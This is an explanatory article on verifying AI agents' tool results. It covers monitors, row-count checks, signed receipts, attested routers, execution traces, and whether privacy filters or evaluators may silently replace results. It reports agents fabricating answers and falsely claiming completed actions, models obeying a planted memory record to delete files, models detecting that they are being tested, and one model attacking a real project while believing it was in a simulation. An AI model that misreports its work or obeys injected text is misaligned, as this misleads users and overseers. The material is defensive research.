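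The monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps. Most of those calls were for step-by-step supervision, since checking the final answer takes at most one. The study didn't run Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, so its results don't show whether using the stronger model for the task itself would work better.

The monitor helped less when tools returned incomplete data, reducing fabricated answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A shortened table produces no error message, so the monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. When it did recalculate a total, it used the same incomplete rows as the agent and got the same wrong total.

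### Warn the agent or withhold the value

A check that finds an error may not change the answer if the agent can ignore it. Dip and colleagues compared several ways of acting on their consistency check, which tests whether a service's counts add up. They had seven open-weight models count records in a catalogue whose faults produced no error messages.

Without protection, 74.0% of the agents' answers were wrong. When the harness warned the agents that a count had failed the check, 70.1% were still wrong. The warning lowered their average stated confidence from 1.00 to 0.43, but they mostly reported the count anyway. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers fell to 18.2%, although the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When the harness withheld the failed count and accepted only checked ones, 1.7% of answers were wrong. Accuracy on tasks without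 faults stayed at 84.9%.

Withholding made the agents safer but rarely got them to the right answer. In runs with faults, correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agents almost always said they couldn't determine the count. The method also depends on its check detecting the fault. On six new kinds of fault, some of which left the counts consistent with each other, 24.5% of the harness's answers were still wrong.

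Letting the harness repair the count itself was riskier. On the new faults, 49 of its repairs were wrong but marked as having passed verification.

The most useful safeguard rejected bad requests before they ran. Dip and colleagues gave agents slightly wrong instructions for nine public services, and the agents answered wrongly 89.8% of the time. When the harness rejected any parameter that was not on the service's published list, wrong answers fell to 21.0% and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8%. With this check, the agent got an error it could fix instead of a plausible wrong number.

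### Checks against the world

Besides checking the tool's reply, the harness can read the record back after the agent changes something and compare it with the change the agent intended. When an agent claimed to have closed issue 377, this check would have shown that the issue was still open.

Reading back also helps when an action succeeds but its confirmation gets lost. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper that checks whether the intended change has already happened and allows another attempt only if it hasn't. When Dip and colleagues had the harness send every call twice without this check, it repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run. Reading back can still mislead if the service returns an old copy, or if the same router forges both replies.

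When an agent reads data, the harness can compare the number of rows received with the number the source holds. Dip and colleagues tested 14 public services, and six of them returned fewer records than the agent had requested and reported no error. The expected number has to come from a separate count, because the rows in a shortened reply don't show how many are missing. A small mismatch may only mean that the data changed between the two requests.

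The broadest check is to get the answer from an independent source. *RIVA* (2026), a system for finding unintended changes in computer configurations, has agents cross-check tool outputs this way.

The table applies these checks to the half-read revenue file from Kaynar and colleagues' tests, for which the agent reported $32,000 instead of $48,750.

| Check | What it would find | Would it catch the error? |
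|---|---|---|
| Compare with the model's knowledge | The model doesn't know the company's sales | No |
| Verify if something conflicts | Nothing conflicts | No |
| Read the file again with the same tool | The result is incomplete again | No |
| Recalculate from the tool's output | The rows received add up to $32,000 | No |
| Read back the finished report | The report says $32,000, as the agent intended | No |
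| Compare row counts | The file has twice as many rows as the agent received | Yes |
| Compare with separate accounts | The accounts say $48,750 | Yes, if they don't share the fault |

Counting rows takes fewer resources than the other check that works, and a harness can do it on every file without calling the model. But it detects only missing or extra rows, so it wouldn't catch a router swapping two digits in the total.

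## Can a tool result be proved genuine?

Cryptography can expose a router that swaps two digits in a revenue total. Suppose the database sends 4,182,300 with a code that only the database could have computed. If the router changes the figure to 4,812,300, anyone who checks the code against it will find that they don't match. Such a code can show where a figure came from and whether someone changed it afterwards, but not whether the company earned that amount.

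### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 256 bits. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. But a hash alone doesn't stop a forger, who can change the text and compute a new hash to match.

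A message authentication code prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. HMAC is a standard way to build one from a hash function. A forger without the key can't compute the right code for the altered total. But the checker needs the same key, so anyone who can check a code can also forge one. That is acceptable inside one company's software, but it doesn't help an auditor who has reason to distrust the company.

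A digital signature uses a pair of keys instead. The signer makes signatures with a private key, which is kept secret, and publishes a public key, which can only check them. An outsider can then verify a signature but not forge one, provided the public key really belongs to the signer.

### A receipt for the revenue query

A receipt is a signed record that a given tool call ran and returned a given output. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS in which the harness creates one for every call. For the revenue query, it would work like this:

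1. The model requests the query. The harness runs it and gets 4,182,300.
2. The harness computes one hash of the query's arguments and another of the raw output.
3. It creates a receipt with a unique identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes, the time, the number of results, and the main facts from the output, here a revenue of 4,182,300.
4. It signs the receipt with a key that the model never receives, and stores it.
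5. The model receives the output and the receipt's identifier. It writes its answer and tags each factual claim with the receipt it relies on and the kind of claim it is, such as a direct report or an inference.
6. A checker finds the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts.

The signature in step 4 is an HMAC:

signature = HMAC(*key*; identifier, tool name, input hash, output hash, time)

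If the model invents a call, the checker finds no receipt for it. The table shows what happens if the call is real but one digit of the total changes. It assumes the harness also keeps the raw output so the checker can hash it again.

| Where the digit changes | Which check fails |
|---|---|
| In the model's answer | The answer doesn't match the recorded revenue |
| At a router between the harness and the model | The answer doesn't match the recorded revenue, if the model repeats the false total |
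| In the stored output | The output doesn't match its hash |
| In the stored output and its hash | The signature is invalid |
| In the revenue recorded on the receipt | None, with the published formula |
| Before the harness hashes the output | None |

The fifth row shows a flaw in the published design. Basu states that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the formula leaves out both that number and the extracted facts. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could therefore change the recorded revenue and keep a valid signature. A simple fix is for the harness to include both fields in the calculation.

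Receipts also give less protection to figures that the model derives. If the agent reports growth of 20.3% based on a false total, the growth figure is an inference. The checker confirms that the facts behind an inference appear in a receipt, but not that the reasoning is valid.

### How many false reports receipts catch

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic agent answers in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The system flagged 91% of the answers with an error and 4% of those without one, and it added about 12 milliseconds per answer.

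| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| A claim that the tool found nothing, when it had found something | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact from the tool | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The overall rate of 91% doesn't quite fit the other numbers. Each of the six kinds of error appeared 200 times, so the overall rate should be the average of the six rates, which is 87%. Some invented calls also went undetected, which is surprising because they have no receipt. Perhaps the checker didn't always recognise that a sentence referred to a call.

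At the reported rates, if 1% of answers contained an error, about four in five flagged answers would be correct. Basu acknowledges that real errors may also be harder to catch than planted ones.

Software can easily check a receipt's signature, but matching a sentence in an agent's reply to a receipt is much harder. Maxwell (2026) tested both in *Epistemic Guard*. The software rejected all 200 receipts with altered contents. In 60 live runs, it then checked whether the agent's reply claimed an action that no receipt supported. It caught 25 of the 26 unsupported replies but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones.

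The zero-knowledge proofs named in Basu's title are a stronger but slower tool. They let someone prove that a computation ran correctly without revealing its private inputs. Basu argues against using them for interactive agents because they can take minutes per query and don't show whether the model's output is true, since a model can run exactly as its developer intended and still invent a revenue figure.

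### Who holds the key?

In NabaOS, the harness holds the key that signs tool receipts. If an agent calls no tool but claims to have closed issue 377, the missing receipt exposes the false claim. But if the harness runs a simulated tool or takes an old total from a cache, it hashes and signs the substitute, and every check passes.

Maxwell instead gives the key to a proxy, a separate program between the harness and the tools. The proxy passes on each call, signs a receipt for the reply and adds it to a log. It also removes the key from the settings it passes to the tools, so they can't sign receipts themselves. Because the receipts are digitally signed, an auditor needs only the public key to check them.

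The receipt also records whether the call completed, failed, was rejected by the server before it ran, or was interrupted by a server crash. An agent therefore can't use a receipt for a failed payment as evidence that the payment went through.

If a hook in the harness later changes the total, the new total won't match the hash on the proxy's receipt. If the harness uses a simulated tool instead, there will be no receipt. Somebody outside the harness has to compare the results with the receipts to detect either problem. The design also assumes that the agent can't reach its tools by another route, such as a command line, and that no other program on the machine can read the key. If the tool server itself returns false data, the receipt will still be valid.

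### Signatures from the tool provider

The tool's provider can sign the result before sending it. If a harness, cache or router then changes a digit, the signature no longer matches, and none of them has the key to make a new one.

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes placing each Model Context Protocol (MCP) message in a signed envelope, without changing the message itself. It also proposes signing tool descriptions so that a client can notice if someone has altered them.

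The signature has to cover the query as well as the answer. Otherwise, a dishonest harness could save the signed total from the second quarter and present it as the answer to a query about the third. To stop someone from replaying an old answer to the same query, the signature also has to cover a time and a nonce, a random value that the sender uses only once. Sharif's proposal includes protection against replay.

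The scheme assumes that the provider is honest, that nobody has stolen its key, and that the checker has the right public key. It also can't distinguish a forgery from a legitimate change. If a privacy filter removes one customer's address, the signature check fails just as it would if a router had changed the total.

### An attested router

A tool provider's signature on a result protects the model only if someone checks it after the last point where the text could change. Model providers don't generally check these signatures, so a router could still change the result on its way to the model. Xie and colleagues have built a router called AEGIS whose operator can't read or alter the traffic.

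AEGIS handles the traffic inside an enclave, a part of the processor that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The hardware hashes the program in the enclave and signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the hash. A small program on the client's side compares this hash with the one it expects and sends the agent's text only if they match. The text travels over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The operator can still choose which account to use and count tokens for billing.

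Xie and colleagues tried four kinds of router attack. All four worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. The AEGIS code that handles the traffic is only 851 lines long and adds about six milliseconds per request.

An attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless. Someone still has to read the source, build the program from it and confirm that the hash matches. To test whether coding agents could help, Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of the security rules in the source. One agent found eight and another found all ten.

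AEGIS assumes an honest model provider and sound hardware, and it excludes physical attacks. That exclusion matters because, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an attack called TEE.fail has extracted attestation keys from two major types of enclave with a device that costs less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a router operator has if they own the server but normally lacks if they rent it in the cloud.

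### Traces that the host can't forge

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) assume in *VET Your Agent* that the host, the party that runs the agent's software, is malicious. Under VET, short for verifiable execution traces, a published document lists the agent's model, tools and other components, along with the kind of proof required for each. A verifier checks the agent's outputs against that document.

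The researchers favour Web Proofs for most web services. An ordinary recording of an encrypted web session can't prove to an outsider that the reply is genuine, because the host shares the session's keys with the service and could have written the reply itself. A Web Proof adds a notary, a third party that helps set up the session and certifies the transcript. The host can hide sensitive parts, such as its access key, but can't change the reply.

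In the revenue example, one proof would show that the accounting service returned 4,182,300, and another would show what the host sent to the model. If the second proof showed 4,812,300, the verifier would know that the host had changed the total.

Calls with a Web Proof typically took less than three times as long as direct calls. For public data such as share prices, the researchers suggest using a proxy in an enclave, which is faster. They combined the two methods in a trading agent that produces a proof for each decision.

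VET assumes that outside services work as described and don't collude with the host. It also can't stop the host from withholding traces. A host could run the trading agent ten times and publish only the run whose decision it preferred, with a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues therefore claim only that a verifier can authenticate the outputs it receives, and leave full independence from the host to later work.

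Proof is harder when the tool is itself an agent, such as one that summarises documents. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes that both agents sign each exchange and that a verifier sometimes reruns the model on the recorded input. Suppose that a substitute model's output would fail this check in a share ε of cases. It would pass *n* random checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the verifier accepts a 5% risk of error, *n* passes in a row imply that

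ε ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 100 passes, ε is at most about 3%. The method requires models that give nearly the same output each time, and this consistency varied by a factor of 5.8 across the nine models in Zhou's study. Zhou also shows that one unverifiable agent breaks the proof for every agent that depends on it.

### Proposals for the Model Context Protocol

MCP has not adopted a scheme for signing tool results or labelling where they came from. The July 2026 revision, which Model Context Protocol (2026) describes as the largest since launch, mainly changed how servers scale, how extensions work and how clients gain authorization. In November 2026, MCP's official index listed 45 final proposals and one accepted proposal, none of which concerned signatures or labels for results.

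One attempt is a signed record called Tool Call Attestation, which had been proposed by May 2026. By then, vaaraio (2026) had also written code for a version of it in *feat(attestation): add SEP-2787 reference implementation (proposed shape)*. The code groups the record's fields by who vouches for them, which would help a checker separate what the agent claimed from what other software observed. The proposal is not in the official index.

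GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote another proposal, still a draft in March 2026, for labels on trust and sensitivity. According to a discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, the labels added to results would include an attribution field and warnings about private data, outside content and malicious activity. These labels would not prove that a result is genuine. Model Context Protocol already treats the labels a server gives its tools as hints, because a dishonest server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only.

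Providers can sign tool results without waiting for a standard. MCP messages have a field for custom data, and Vouched, a company that sells identity checks for agents, describes servers that use this field to attach a signed proof to each response. But ordinary clients ignore custom fields they don't recognise, so only a client built to verify the signature will do so.

Outside MCP, Sharif submitted a draft describing the signed envelopes to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and revised it in August 2026. It is an individual submission that the organisation has not adopted as a standard. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a narrower approach, which signs the decision to allow or refuse a call. Such a receipt could prove that the agent had permission to query the revenue database, but not what the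 database returned.

### Ran, unaltered, complete, true

A proof might support four claims about a result: that the call ran, that nobody altered the output, that the output is complete, and that it is true. The table shows how far each scheme supports these claims if its assumptions hold.

| Scheme | The call ran | The output is unaltered | The output is complete | The output is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
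| Receipt from the harness | Yes, if the harness is honest | Since the harness signed it | No | No |
| Receipt from a separate proxy | Yes, if the tool server is honest | Since it reached the proxy | No | No |
| Signature from the tool provider | Yes, if the provider is honest | Since the provider signed it | Only if the provider also signs a statement of completeness | No |
| Attested router | No | While it passes through the router | No | No |
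| Verifiable execution trace | Yes, for calls with a proof | Since it left the service | No | No |

A signature can't prove that a result is complete, because it covers only the data the signer received or sent. In the earlier test where a file read returned half the rows, a receipt for those rows would have been valid, and so would the agent's total of $32,000. The provider could sign a statement that the table has 212 rows and that all 212 are in the reply. A checker could then detect a missing row, but would still rely on the provider's count.

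The record of calls can be incomplete too. An agent might run three queries and delete the receipts for two of them. To make deletions detectable, each receipt can include the hash of the one before it, so that removing a receipt from the middle breaks the chain. Removing the latest receipts still leaves a valid chain, so someone outside the system needs a copy of the most recent hash to detect it.

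No scheme can prove that a result is true, because that depends on facts outside the data. If a clerk enters 4,812,300 in the accounts by mistake, the database returns that figure, the provider signs it and the router delivers it unchanged. In Basu's test, 98.7% of the claims with the highest trust rating were correct, and most of the remaining errors came from the tool itself. Basu warns that someone who controls a tool could use it to get false information marked "Fully Verified".

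A signature from the provider is still useful when the result is false. It shows that the error arose at the provider or in its sources, and the provider can't easily deny having sent the result.

### Does the evidence support the claim?

A genuine result doesn't help the user if the agent attaches it to the wrong claim. For example, an agent could cite a valid receipt for last year's revenue to support a figure for this year. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ties each claim to its evidence to prevent such mix-ups. Each receipt contains the claim's exact position in the answer, the passage it cites, the version of the source, and a hash of everything the agent did up to that point.

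The researchers made 1,280 swaps, moving evidence between claims, runs or versions of a source, and their checker detected 1,275 of them. When they moved evidence between claims, a citation and a separate log detected only 18% of the swaps. Adding a shared run number raised this to 23%, while the joint receipt detected 99%.

These figures measure whether the records belong together, not whether the passage supports the claim. In another test, the checker rejected all 144 receipts with structural damage, such as a changed quotation or reordered events. But a simple rule for judging support accepted all 16 misleading claims that the researchers had written to fool it.

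The rule accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the source. It splits numbers at their commas and ignores single characters. Suppose the source reads "Third-quarter revenue was 4,182,300" and the claim reads "Third-quarter revenue was 4,812,300". Five of the claim's six remaining words and number parts appear in the source, so the rule would accept the false total.

A stricter rule that also checks for conflicting numbers, names and statements did better. On 384 pairs of claims and sources that people had judged independently, it accepted 7.3% of the unsupported claims, and 9.4% when the errors were of new kinds. The whole design assumes that the software that runs the agent and records its actions can be trusted.

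### Why the checks should run outside the model

A model can't safely check a signature by reading it. It would have to do a long, exact calculation, and for an HMAC it would also need the secret key, which it might reveal or misuse. If the model instead relies on a line saying the result was verified, an attacker can write the same line. A simulator could write it too, so the line doesn't help an agent that suspects it is in a simulation.

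Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested what happens when models have to judge such text themselves. In one test, a record in the agent's memory contained a request to delete files, with a reason but no claim of authority. All ten model services tested carried out the deletion. A probe could read from the activations of four open-weight models whether text came from the system, the user or memory. But the probe seems to have picked up mostly formatting, so this result is not evidence that the models recognised which sources to trust.

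Leong then put the check in a separate program, which inspects signed records before the model sees them and limits what the agent can delete. It rejected all 750 forged, tampered, replayed and unsigned records that Leong gave it. Across 1,350 trials in a test environment, no deletion reached a file outside the permitted scope, despite 83 attempts. Of those attempts, 34 used a link to disguise the target and would have passed a check of the file path alone.

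Leong cautions that these results show the program works as designed, not that it would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. Rejecting a record with an invalid signature is a fixed rule, so a correct program should get a perfect score. The study first appeared in August 2026. In an October revision, Leong narrowed its claims and asked readers not to cite the first version for its headline results. The revision comes with no code or data, so outsiders can't rerun the test.

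The program also had no defence against a harmful request from someone with valid permission. When the sender had permission for the files, the agent deleted them in 31 of 42 trials.

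## When may a result be replaced without telling the agent or the user?

Changing a signed tool result invalidates its signature, whether a privacy filter or a forger makes the change. The two cases differ in who made the change, why, and whom they told.

A company that replaces a tool result could tell four parties. The agent can act on the notice immediately, for example by looking for another source. The user can decide how far to rely on the answer. The business that deploys the agent is responsible for what the agent does, but may not know how a filter from another supplier works. A later auditor needs enough information to work out what happened. Agents rarely pass their doubts on to users, so a developer who wants the user to know should have the program display the notice directly.

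### One address and three filters

Suppose an employee of an online shop asks an agent to send a customer a replacement kettle and to say whether it will arrive by Friday. The agent looks up the customer's record, which contains an address in Leeds. A filter removes the address before the model reads the record, and leaves one of three things in its place:

- a marked placeholder, "[address removed by privacy filter]";
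- a realistic false address, "27 Park Road, Bristol";
- an error, "record unavailable".

| Left in place of the address | Privacy | The agent's reasoning | The user's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | Hides the address but shows that someone hid it | The agent knows what is missing and why | The employee can learn why the agent stopped |
| False address | Hides the address and the fact that anything is hidden | The agent plans a delivery to the wrong city | The employee sees an ordinary confirmation |
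| Error | Hides the address, unless the agent finds it elsewhere | The agent knows the address is missing but not why | The employee may think the database is broken |

The false address does the most damage here. The agent promises delivery by Friday, books a courier to Bristol, and sends the kettle to a stranger in a parcel with the customer's name on it. So the customer doesn't get the kettle, and the filter has also harmed their privacy.

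The error is safer, but it can undermine the filter. An agent that thinks the database is down may search old emails for the address, without breaking any rule it knows of. Unexpected tool failures also often induce misaligned behaviour, according to Williams and colleagues, who used simulated deployments at OpenAI to test models before release. An error that gives the true reason, such as "policy does not allow access to addresses", avoids most of these problems, but it is then effectively a placeholder with an error flag.

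An agent can still complete a task when the filter uses a placeholder. The filter can replace the address with "[customer address 17]", and the harness can restore the real address when the agent passes this label to the courier's booking tool. The kettle then goes to Leeds, although the model never read the address. The agent can't estimate the delivery time from the label, so the filter might leave the city visible or let the courier's tool work out the date.

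### Can a placeholder give the secret away?

The best privacy argument for a false address is that a placeholder can itself reveal something sensitive. Say 10 of the shop's 1,000 customers are hiding from violent former partners, and the filter removes only their addresses. Anyone who sees a placeholder then knows that the customer is in hiding.

The filter can reduce this leak by hiding other addresses too. Let *s* be the share of customers who need protection and *u* the share of the remaining customers whose addresses the filter also hides. The probability that a placeholder belongs to a protected customer is

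*s* / (*s* + *u*(1 − *s*))

With *s* = 1% and *u* = 0, the probability is 100%. It falls to about 5% if the filter also hides a fifth of the other addresses, and to 1% if it hides them all. The placeholder then reveals nothing, because 1% is also the probability for a customer picked at random. The leak comes from hiding only some addresses, so a business can stop it by hiding every address instead of inventing fake ones, but its agents then lose addresses they could have used safely.

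Another option is a message that is true in several situations. "No address is available through this tool" is accurate whether the customer never gave an address or the filter withheld it. If many records have no address, the message reveals little about whether the filter withheld one.

False addresses can also reveal which customers are protected. A false address will be exposed if it changes between lookups or conflicts with the customer's phone code or delivery history. To keep each address the same, the filter needs a stored list or a secret key, and anyone who obtains either can identify the protected customers.

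A false address may still be justified if someone dangerous can read the agent's results and any sign of concealment would put a person at risk. The shop would then need to stop the agent from booking deliveries to that address, and at least one staff member would have to know why.

### Why testers keep quiet

Testers have a stronger case for secrecy. They can't safely give an unreleased model access to live systems, and a model that knows its tools are simulated may behave differently.

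Testers can imitate real tools closely, as Williams and colleagues did in their work on OpenAI's internal coding agents. Their simulator could consult the original conversation, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from the time of the conversation, so some of its "simulated" results were real outputs from an old copy.

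To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same conversation and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all four, which is about chance. The test covered only one judge looking at the last turn of a conversation, so a different model might still notice contradictions over a long task.

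Not telling the agent that a result was replaced achieves less when the test is unrealistic, because the agent may already recognise it as a test. In the same study, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. But GPT-5.2 was shown a complete run and asked directly. In alignment tests, the model under test mentioned being evaluated in only 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, so a notice could still change its behaviour in many of the others.

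A tester could instead give the agent a general warning. Volunteers in a drug trial agree that they may get a placebo, without being told whether they will. A developer could likewise tell a model that some of its sessions use simulated tools and that it should treat every session as real. The warning is honest and doesn't reveal which sessions are simulated. But an agent could use it as an excuse, as Mythos 5 used its belief that it was in a simulation when it attacked a real project.

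In a test, only the agent needs to be unaware that a result was replaced. The tester knows the results are invented and can keep them away from anyone who might rely on them. This justification for secrecy no longer applies if, for example, an invented revenue total ends up in a company's dashboard.

### Objections to silent replacement

The most direct objection is that an agent with false information gives confident false answers. A false detail that is harmless in one task may still cause harm in another. The address in Bristol would have done no harm if the employee had asked only what was wrong with the old kettle, but the filter changes the record before the model decides how to use it, and the agent may save the address in its notes for a later task. Only someone who controls every later use can promise that the false detail is harmless. A tester with a fixed set of tasks may be able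 to promise this, but a shop with a general-purpose agent can't because it doesn't control what the agent will be asked to do.

Silent replacement also makes it hard to trace responsibility. When the customer complains, the courier can show that it delivered the parcel to the address on the booking, and the transcript shows that the agent copied the address correctly. Both records are accurate, but neither shows that the filter replaced the address.

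A company can answer this objection by telling the auditor but not the agent. A protected log would record the real address, the false one and the reason for the change. This works well for tests, because the testers review the runs anyway and nobody acts on the results before then. In a live service it works less well, because the auditor reads the log after the parcel has gone to the false address in Bristol. Somebody also has to suspect a problem before they open the log, and a plausible false address is unlikely to raise suspicion.

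A third objection is that secret tests teach agents to discount genuine results. Models can learn about staged tests from published research, so staying silent during one run doesn't keep the practice secret. But labelling some simulations makes the unlabelled sessions more credible. If 100 of 10,000 sessions are simulated and none are labelled, each session has a 1% chance of being simulated. If the developer labels 90 of them, the chance for an unlabelled session falls to about 0.1% (10 of 9,910). This helps only if the agent can trust the labels and the secret tests don't all look alike. If all ten were hacking exercises, an agent given such an exercise would still have good reason to suspect a test.

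This is a reason to run fewer secret tests, but not to stop them entirely. A developer could tell the agent by default when its tools are simulated, and withhold this only in tests that a notice would spoil. For example, a developer probably needs secrecy to test whether an agent would steal refund money, but probably not to test whether it can fill in a refund form correctly.

### Telling the agent afterwards

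Psychologists who deceive volunteers in an experiment usually explain the deception afterward. A harness can likewise reveal a substituted result in the last message of a session, but this has less effect if the agent doesn't remember it in the next session.

A late notice can still be useful if it comes before the agent's final report. The agent can then correct the report, delete the false address from its notes and warn anyone it has sent the address to, but it may not be able to call back the courier. So for live work, the notice has to come before the first action the agent can't undo, and by then there is usually little reason to keep the substitution secret.

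Disclosing the replacement afterward could also strengthen the third objection. If a developer trains later models on many transcripts that end by revealing that the results were invented, those models may learn to expect invented results in real sessions. A developer can limit this by keeping such transcripts out of training, or by balancing them with sessions in which suspicious results turned out to be real.

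### What developers have published

Anthropic announced *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 in *Claude's new constitution*. A copy from June 2026 states that the company cares about being honest with Claude but is still working out how to balance this honesty against other needs, including tests in "artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or infeasible to test for real".

Anthropic promises to tell Claude "the things it needs to know about its situation" and hopes to help Claude "trust us when it counts", but doesn't specify which things or when. It also leaves open what kind of consent Claude could give to experiments. These passages don't rule out undisclosed tests, but they treat them as a drawback that needs to be justified.

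They also describe what Anthropic owes Claude, not what a shop that uses Claude owes it. The constitution advises Claude to use judgment about tools. For example, Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault. This is sensible, but an agent that follows it will also trust a false address from a normally reliable database. Whoever silently replaces a result is therefore responsible for the replacement.

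The same document gives an example of a business restricting an agent openly. An airline instructs Claude not to discuss the weather, and Claude tells a customer who asks that it can't discuss the subject. The airline doesn't have to explain its reasons or supply a false forecast. Similarly, the shop's employee can see from a marked placeholder that something has been withheld, even if the reason isn't given.

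In *Being Honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden, one of the outside commenters on the constitution, gives a more practical reason for honesty. Developers may one day want to offer an AI system a deal, such as a reward for revealing that its goals conflict with theirs. The system has little reason to accept if it thinks the offer is another test. Finnveden suggests that developers reserve a marker for statements they guarantee to be true, which would still let them run deceptive tests without the marker. The argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems have moral status. But the marker would do little for ordinary tool results, most of which come from other companies. A forger could also copy it unless software removed it from all outside text.

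OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should be transparent about what they know and don't know. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may use priorities that the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows these assumptions so that the user can correct them. An agent can't disclose a false address in this way, because nothing marks the address as an assumption.

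The Model Spec also has a chain of command, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, quotes a rule that tool outputs "are assumed to contain untrusted data" and that the model must treat any instructions in them as information. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi's commentary on the October revision, calls the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The quoted rule guards against prompt injection but doesn't settle whether the agent should believe an address in a tool output.

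thezvi also lists the sources of risk in the revised document: manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. The false address doesn't fit easily into any of these. The shop's own filter supplied it, the model used it correctly, and nobody gave a harmful instruction.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing this problem in its record-keeping rules. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system. The article doesn't mention replaced tool results. A replacement that could lead to a wrongful rejection is arguably relevant to risk, so a careful provider would log it, but providers can mostly decide what to record.

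This duty would not require anyone to tell the agent or the user about the change, and it would not apply to an ordinary delivery agent, which is not a high-risk system. It has not taken effect yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

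The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may also apply to a realistic false address, because it requires personal data to be accurate. If the agent saves the address in Bristol under the customer's name, the shop holds inaccurate data about that customer. Neither law has a specific rule on silent replacement, so regulators and courts will have to decide how far the laws' general duties cover it.

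Contracts can add duties. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that, from 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy requires businesses to have qualified humans oversee decisions that affect people's health, finances, legal rights or livelihoods, and to tell those people that AI was used. As reported, the policy covers the use of AI, not changes to the data the AI reads. But a reviewer who sees only the substituted figure can't oversee the decision properly, so the rule gives businesses a good reason to show reviewers any replacement.

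### What the log must contain

Common advice on logging doesn't cover replacements. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends recording tool calls, authorization decisions, accessed resources and unusual sequences of privileged actions. Such a log could show that the agent was authorized to look up the customer and did so, but not which address it read. An auditor could reconstruct the replacement from the log entry in the table.

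| Field | Entry for the customer's address | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Customer lookup, call 7 | Which request the result answered |
| Original | Encrypted copy or keyed hash | What the tool returned |
| Substitute | "[address removed by privacy filter]" | What the model read |
| Rule | "Hide home addresses", version 12 | Why the filter changed it, and which other results it changed |
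| Time | 3 November 2026, 10:42:07 | Which later steps could have relied on it |
| Who was told | Agent: in the result. Employee: on screen. Shop: in the filter's settings | Who could have prevented a mistake |

An ordinary hash protects an address poorly, because someone with a list of all the addresses in a country could hash each one and look for a match. An ordinary computer could do this for 30 million addresses in about a minute. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The auditor can use the keyed hash to confirm a suspected address but not to recover an unknown one, so if the customer has since moved and the shop has overwritten the record, the auditor needs the encrypted copy. That copy is sensitive, so the shop should restrict access to it and delete it when the period for complaints or audits ends.

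The last field should record what each person or agent received. The employee may not have seen a notice in the filter's settings, and a notice in a tool result may disappear when the harness compacts the transcript.

Simulated tools need a slightly different log entry because they have no original result. The log should record that the tool never ran, and which model and prompt produced the substitute. Strands Agents' simulator records the tool's name, the arguments, the invented response and the time, but it has no field for who knew about the simulation. It also discards older calls, so a tester who expects an audit has to save them elsewhere.

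An auditor can check a log entry by applying the recorded version of the rule to the original result, then comparing the output with the logged substitute and the text in the model's transcript. If a filter chooses false addresses at random, rerunning it will produce a different address, so the log has to store the exact one the agent read.
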